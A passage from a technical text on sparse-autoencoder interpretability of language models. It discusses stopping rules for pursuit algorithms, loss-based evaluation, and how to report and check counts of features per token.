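Pursuit treats all directions in activation space alike, but the rest of the network does not. For a small error e, the KL divergence is approximately

½ eᵀGe,

where G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that some errors have no effect on the output at all, and that G changes from one activation to another. Two errors of the same length can therefore have very different effects.

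The differences can be large. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found that the most sensitive directions tested changed the KL divergence up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive ones. Suppose that the fourth atom of activation A lies in such a sensitive direction, so that each unit of missing energy there adds 0.07 to the KL divergence. In the other four directions it adds 0.001. If the effects simply add up, the pursuit gives:

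| Atoms | Energy left | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A 90% energy threshold stops after two atoms, with 93% of the energy explained but nearly half of the KL divergence left. The fourth atom explains 1.2% of the energy but accounts for almost all of the remaining divergence. The fifth atom has the same coefficient but almost no effect on the divergence, so no energy-based rule can distinguish it from the fourth.

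In Vompa's comparison on Qwen3-4B, the TopK SAE raised the loss 2.5 times as much as the MP-SAE, although both explained about 99.9% of the variance. A single dominant direction can produce such a high figure. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% unexplained once the largest direction was set aside. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B and found almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) between unexplained variance and errors in predicting how combinations of features affect the model's behaviour.

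Within a single model and layer, the size of the residual is still a reasonable guide, on average, to its effect on the loss, since Engels and colleagues found that both the linear and the nonlinear part of the SAE error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. But residuals of equal size may have different effects on individual tokens.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In early experiments on GPT-2, SAE reconstruction errors changed the model's output much more than random errors of the same length. Researchers called the SAE errors pathological because this difference suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model needs.

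Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random error lies mostly in directions the model hardly uses. For a fairer baseline, they took the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error.

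Against these baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched errors, but the results varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this view. It moved activations gradually towards different targets and recorded the step at which the model's response changed most sharply. The sharpest change came at around step 41 when the target was a real activation or an SAE reconstruction, and at around step 52 when the target was random.

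The evidence now suggests that SAE errors are about as harmful as other errors that resemble real activations, at least in GPT-2. A residual threshold based on evenly spread noise would still underestimate the damage from SAE errors.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that as they increased the length of an error, the KL divergence stayed almost flat at first and then rose more steeply, so reducing an error that is already small may bring little benefit. When they scaled errors from different SAEs to the same length, those from ordinary SAEs with a lower L0 had a larger effect. A residual of a given length may therefore do more damage when it comes from a sparser decomposition, which is a reason not to reuse one error threshold across dictionaries.

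### A stopping rule based on the loss

If the aim is to preserve the model's output, the pursuit could stop when the output is close enough to the original. For one token, the rule would work as follows:

1. Run the unmodified model on the text and save its output probabilities.
2. Run the pursuit on the token up to a cap, saving the reconstruction after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 atoms.
3. Put each reconstruction in place of the token's activation and run the later layers again.
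4. Average the KL divergence over the token's own prediction and those at the next 16 positions, since later tokens can also draw on its activation.
5. Pick the smallest number of atoms at which the KL divergence is below a chosen limit and stays below it for all the larger numbers.

The last condition is necessary because an extra atom can make the output worse. Suppose the effects of two missing atoms on the output cancel each other. Adding only one of the atoms reduces the residual but removes the cancellation.

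The rule takes a lot of compute because each reconstruction needs a partial run of the model. With seven reconstructions per token, a million tokens need seven million partial runs. The pursuit itself can also be slow. On one graphics card, Mendoza-Smith's OMP code processed 207 tokens per second with the ordinary Pythia-70M dictionary, while the SAE's encoder processed about 2.2 million.

Estimating the effect from gradients would take less compute. One backward pass gives the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to every activation in the text. Leaving out a residual r changes the loss by roughly −⟨g, r⟩, which takes one inner product per step to compute. The estimate is reliable only for small residuals, and it can be negative when an error improves the prediction. This method doesn't work for the KL divergence, because its gradient is zero at the original activation. Estimating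 the change in KL divergence would require an estimate of G instead.

#### Replacing one token or all of them

Replacing one token's activation with its reconstruction shows how that reconstruction affects the loss. However, this can understate the damage, because the model can still get some of the missing information from the intact activations of other tokens. Replacing all tokens' activations together prevents this and gives the usual loss-recovered score. But errors at different tokens can then add up or cancel out, so the score doesn't show how many atoms any one token needs.

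Replacing all tokens is more useful for setting a parameter they share, such as a fixed count k, a residual threshold or the penalty λ from the chapter on shared budgets. The user can run the pursuit once up to a cap, build the reconstructions for eight settings of the rule, and run the model once for each. The best setting has the lowest mean L0 among those that keep the increase in loss below a chosen limit, such as 0.05. Including the unmodified run, this takes nine runs over the evaluation text, regardless of its length. The same runs can compare different rules at equal mean L0.

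#### Dependence on the evaluation text

The number of atoms a loss-based rule selects also depends on the text after the token. Suppose an activation for a person's name includes an atom for gender. Leaving that atom out may have a large effect on the loss if a pronoun appears within the next few words, but the rule may drop it if the text ends after the name, even though the activation is almost the same. A mix of code, conversation and long documents would therefore give different counts from news articles alone.

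Next-token loss adds its own noise. If a reconstruction raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.3, the loss at that position falls by 0.41, even though the output has changed substantially. The KL divergence avoids this but still depends on the context. With either measure, the user should choose the limit on one set of texts and report the result on another.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a stopping rule based on per-token loss or KL divergence. The closest work uses the model's output in training instead. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes SAEs to reduce the KL divergence, which changes the dictionary and encoder but does not decide when a pursuit should stop. Training on the output also doesn't guarantee atoms that affect it more. Lee and Heimersheim found, contrary to their expectation, that the directions in SAEs trained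 this way were no more influential than those in ordinary SAEs.

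## Reporting how many features a token uses

For a given activation, a count such as "this token uses 40 features" depends on the dictionary, the algorithm, the stopping rule and its setting, and the smallest coefficient counted. The count is of dictionary atoms, which are only candidate features.

The number of features a token uses depends on the dictionary, because one atom can replace several. If ITDA had stored activation B as an atom, B's count would be 1 instead of 6.

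The choice of algorithm can change the count even when the dictionary contains the right atoms. In the earlier three-atom example, where x = d₁ + d₂, MP and OMP both start with the wrong atom, d₃. OMP's third refit sets the coefficient of d₃ to zero, so the count is 2. MP only moves that coefficient closer to zero each time it picks d₃ again, so the count stays at 3. Rounding may turn OMP's zero into a number like 10⁻¹⁷, so a program that counts nonzero coefficients needs a cut-off even with OMP.

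The stopping rule can change which activation has the most atoms. Stopping at 90% of the energy gives 2, 6 and 2 atoms for A, B and C, so B has the most. Stopping at a residual energy of at most 25 gives 1, 4 and 5, so C has the most. A fixed count of three gives 3, 3 and 3, a minimum coefficient of 2.5 gives 2, 6 and 5, and a residual energy of at most 10 gives 2, 5 and 5.

### Means, differences and counts for a network

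Researchers use counts to support three different claims, which need different evidence.

The mean number of features per token (mean L0) often just reflects a setting. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* includes BatchTopK SAEs trained with k = 20 on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their mean L0 was 19.0 and 19.7. Gemma's activations have three times as many dimensions, and its SAE explained only 73% of the variance, compared with 94% for Pythia. The means are similar because k was the same, so they give no information about the two models. Mean L0 also reflects a setting when the user has calibrated a residual threshold to a target L0. It is more informative if the stopping rule fixes something else, such as the share of energy explained, because it then measures how many atoms of a particular dictionary that share requires.

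A difference in feature count between tokens is meaningful only if the stopping rule sets the count by how many atoms each activation needs. A fixed count can't show a difference, and AdaptiveK's formula gives more atoms to text with a higher predicted complexity, whether or not they are needed. The comparison must also control for the activation's norm. An absolute threshold of 10 gives C more atoms than A, although C is just A multiplied by ten. The simplest control is to compare tokens with similar norms and similar positions in the text, then check whether a relative rule gives the same answer.

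Missing atoms can also create a difference in counts. In the earlier example where A has a leftover that matches no atom, A uses 36 atoms and B uses 5 under a residual threshold of 10, but A uses 2 and B uses 6 under a minimum coefficient of 2.5. A dictionary trained mostly on prose could therefore make code appear to use more features than prose under a residual threshold and fewer under a gain rule. If code uses more atoms under both rules, missing atoms are a less likely explanation.

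The strongest claim is that the network itself represents a certain number of features in an activation. A plausible count doesn't establish this, because the atoms must also match the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested several SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features per sample. They trained the SAEs with 3,200 atoms and set the target L0 to the true average of 20. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but its atoms closely matched only three of the 3,200 features.

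The TopK SAE, by contrast, recovered 99.9% of the features, but its count was exactly right for only about 9% of samples. It always used 20 features, while the number actually active varied from sample to sample. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other SAEs recovered 7% to 9%.

No published result seems to establish how many features a token uses in a real network. *Sparse but Wrong* argues for an average L0 of around 200 when training on two language models, but this setting is meant to limit the mixing of features and doesn't measure how many features any one token uses.

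A correction factor is also an unsafe way to convert atom counts into feature counts. SAEs often split one feature across several atoms, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measurements averaging around 1.5 to 3 atoms per feature. Dividing 40 atoms by 2.5 would give 16 features, but this could be too low for a single token. Each atom of a split feature covers a different share of the samples, so often only one is active on a given token. Splitting therefore inflates the number of atoms used across a dataset more than the number used on one token. Absorption can lower the count.

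### When most of the counted atoms hardly matter

A supplementary test in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much a raw count of atoms can differ from the number that matter. In this type of SAE, each atom has a state that carries over from one token to the next. The new state is λ times the old state plus (1 − λ) times the atom's activation on the current token. Each atom has its own learned λ, and the decoder reconstructs the network's activation from the states.

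States fade but rarely reach zero. With λ = 0.5, an atom that activates once with a value of 10 still has a state of about 0.005 ten tokens later. On Pythia-160M, about 22 atoms activate on each token, but an average of 475.5 have non-zero states. On Gemma 2 2B, about 23 activate and an average of 559.5 have non-zero states.

To test whether the extra states improve reconstruction, the researchers kept only the largest states for each token and set the rest to zero:

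| States kept per token | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.1% | 68.9% |
| 40 | 93.1% | 71.8% |
| 80 | 93.3% | 72.5% |
| All | 93.3% | 72.5% |

Most of the non-zero states are small leftovers from earlier tokens that add almost nothing to the reconstruction. For the same SAE on Pythia, one could report that a token uses 22, 40 or 476 features, depending on which values are counted and how much of the reconstruction one wants to keep.

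However, many small entries can together explain a substantial share of the variance. The researchers ran the same test on the method from *Priors in Time*, which combines a sparse code with a dense one predicted from earlier tokens. On Pythia, it had about 2,660 non-zero entries per token. The largest 320 explained 70.3% of the variance, while all of them explained 91.3%.

The same test works for a pursuit. The user keeps the K largest coefficients for each token, refits them by least squares and records the drop in explained variance. If removing half the atoms causes almost no drop, the full count is weak evidence of how the activation is built.

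### Equal error does not give comparable counts

Stopping every pursuit at the same error might seem to make counts comparable between networks. The residuals in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* show why it doesn't. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on 30 kinds of activations from language, text, image and image–text models. They scaled every activation to length one, so differences in norm can't explain the results. These are some of the residuals for a dataset of captioned images called COCO, with 8,192 atoms:

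| Activations | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v1.5, captions | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.118 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, captions | 0.195 | 0.166 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B, captions | 0.286 | 0.248 | 0.221 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 0.330 | 0.274 | 0.222 |
| BEiT-large, images | 0.454 | 0.415 | 0.370 |

To reach a residual of about 0.22, CLIP needs fewer than 32 atoms for a caption but about 128 for an image. Qwen3-4B needs about 128 for a caption, and BEiT-large needs more than 128 for an image.

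These differences could mean that images contain more features than captions, or that a dictionary of 8,192 atoms covers images less well. For the image model DINOv2-base, doubling the dictionary to 16,384 atoms nearly halved the number of atoms needed for a similar error. With the larger dictionary, 32 atoms left a residual of 0.355, close to the 0.348 that 64 atoms left with the smaller one.

The number of atoms needed to reach a given residual also depends on the data. With 32 atoms, Nomic Embed left a residual of 0.167 on COCO. On captions from CC3M, a larger and more varied dataset, it left 0.198 even with 128 atoms.

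For their main experiments, the researchers set k to 32 for text models, 64 for image–text models and 128 for image models, because they expected images to contain more information than one-sentence captions. This is a reasonable way to choose k, but these SAEs can't then be used as evidence that images have four times as many features as text, because that ratio comes from the researchers' choice of k.

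The same k can also describe very different decompositions. With k = 32, the researchers found that the 95th percentile of the non-zero coefficients was about 19 times the 5th percentile for Nomic Embed and 6 times for BEiT-large. L0 is 32 in both cases because it counts each atom with a non-zero coefficient as one feature, regardless of the coefficient's size.

### Measures without a hard cut-off

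An effective number gives strong atoms more weight than weak ones, so it needs no cut-off. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) argues for such a measure because L0 is unstable. Adding a tiny amount to every coefficient would raise L0 to the size of the dictionary while hardly changing the vector.

The first step is to give each atom a share wᵢ, and the shares add up to one. They can be based on magnitude, |zᵢ| / Σ|zⱼ|, or on squared coefficients, zᵢ² / Σzⱼ². There are then two common formulas:

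exponential of entropy = exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

inverse sum of squares = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

Both formulas give n when n atoms have equal coefficients, and less than L0 when the coefficients are unequal. With squared coefficients, the second formula is the participation ratio, (Σzᵢ²)² / Σzᵢ⁴. With magnitudes, it is (Σ|zᵢ|)² / Σzᵢ², which the 2012 paper calls numerical sparsity. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) places L0, the exponential of entropy and numerical sparsity in one family, with a parameter that controls how much small coefficients count.

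Activation A has magnitudes 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, so its magnitude shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Their entropy is 1.875 bits, and 2 to the power of 1.875 is 3.7. Its participation ratio is 86² / 4,370, or 1.7. The last column of the table adds the 31 atoms that a residual threshold of 10 assigned to A's unmatched leftover, assuming that they are all different:

| Measure | A | B | A with 31 chance atoms |
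|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Exponential of entropy, magnitudes | 3.7 | 5.9 | 22 |
| Numerical sparsity | 3.0 | 5.9 | 12 |
| Exponential of entropy, squared coefficients | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1.7 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

L0 is similar for A and B, but all the effective numbers show that A's energy is concentrated in fewer atoms. A measure without a cut-off isn't necessarily robust, though. Adding the chance atoms raises both magnitude-based measures about fourfold or more, because many small magnitudes add up to a large share of the total, while the participation ratio hardly changes.

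The participation ratio achieves this by giving almost no weight to weak atoms, including ones that matter. In the previous chapter's example, A's fourth atom accounted for nearly half of the effect on the model's output but has only 1.2% of the energy. An effective number also doesn't depend on the activation's norm, so A and C always get the same value. It counts two nearly identical atoms as separate and leaves out whatever the pursuit left unexplained. The stopping rule still has to be reported, because if the pursuit stops after three atoms of B, the participation ratio is exactly 3 instead of 5.6.

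Some papers calculate an effective number of atoms for a whole dataset rather than for each token. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) adds up each SAE atom's magnitudes over all samples, then calculates the exponential of the entropy. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 atoms were active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600. This number measures how evenly the dataset uses the dictionary. If each of 1,000 tokens used one atom with the same magnitude, and no two tokens shared an atom, the effective number would be 1,000 for the dataset and 1 for each token.

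Bereska and colleagues also found that the effective number levelled off as they enlarged the dictionary when the sparsity penalty in training was strong enough, but kept growing when the penalty was weak. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating the effective number as a literal count of features. The same caution applies to effective numbers for single tokens.

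### Checking a count

A single feature count is hard to interpret without knowing how it changes under other reasonable choices. The following checks can all use the same sample of tokens.

A paper should report the count for settings from at least half to double the chosen one. To support a claim about the network itself, the count should hardly change over some range of settings. B's count is 6 for any minimum coefficient up to 3, but A's is 5, 3, 2 and 1 at minimums of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If real activations behave like A, no setting gives a natural count. A claim that one group of tokens uses more features than another is easier to defend, since the difference only has to keep the same direction across the settings tested.

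It helps to report the count under a second stopping rule and with a second algorithm. A residual threshold and a gain rule make a good pair because they respond in opposite ways to atoms missing from the dictionary. Comparing MP with OMP shows how many of the selected atoms depend on the algorithm. This matters most for weak atoms, where gradient pursuit and SAE encoders also disagree.

A report should repeat the count with two other dictionaries, one of a different size and one trained by the same method with a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAE atoms that fail to reappear with a new seed activate less often on average and tend to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Reporting how many of a token's atoms have a close match in a second dictionary shows how much of the count is reproducible.

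A useful baseline for the feature count is the number of random atoms needed to explain the same share of an activation. With 32,768 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the best atom explains about 0.8% of the remaining energy, so a pursuit would need at least 290 of them to explain 90% of an activation. A trained dictionary that needs 40 atoms fits the activations far better than chance, while one that needs 250 fits them only slightly better than chance.

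In a stricter comparison, Korznikov and colleagues started the atoms of an SAE in random directions and let training move each by at most about 37 degrees. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160, this SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one and 58% for one whose atoms couldn't move. So a good reconstruction with 160 atoms is weak evidence that the network has 160 corresponding features.

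To check a feature count, the user can run the same pursuit on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, rescaled to the same lengths. These vectors have no sparse features beyond what the mean and covariance produce. If the pursuit uses as many atoms on them as on the real activations, the count reflects these general properties of the data. A comparison between code and prose requires separate random vectors for each group. If the random vectors show the same difference in counts, that difference is not evidence that code contains more features.

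The median and quartiles describe a skewed distribution of features per token better than the mean alone. A report also needs the share of tokens that reach the step cap and the share with no atoms, which a mean can hide. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports the share with no atoms next to L0, and it was zero for the SAEs used in the evaluation. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens.

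### A badly and a well reported claim

Here is an invented example of a badly reported claim:

> Layer 12 uses 40 features per token, and code uses more features than prose.

Suppose a report claims that tokens use 40 features on average and that code tokens use more. If the user calibrated a threshold to a mean L0 of 40, the average only repeats that setting. Code tokens could use more features because their activations have larger norms or because the dictionary has few atoms for code. A reader cannot tell whether any of these explanations applies, because the claim omits the dictionary, the algorithm and the stopping rule.

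A better version, also with invented numbers, would be:

OMP decomposed centred activations from layer 12 using an SAE dictionary of 32,768 unit-length atoms. Explaining 80% of a token's energy took a median of 38 atoms for code (quartiles 27 and 55) and 29 for prose (quartiles 21 and 41), counting only atoms with coefficients above 0.01 in absolute value. The tokens came from 500 documents of each kind and were matched for norm and position. Every token had at least one atom, and 0.4% reached the cap of 300. Code also needed more atoms than prose at energy targets of 70% and 90%, and with MP, a minimum-gain rule, a dictionary half the size, or a dictionary trained from another seed. With a random dictionary, both kinds of text needed about 210 atoms. Random vectors with each group's mean, covariance and lengths showed no difference between the groups. These counts compare code and prose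 under the stated dictionaries and rules, and do not estimate how many features the network uses.
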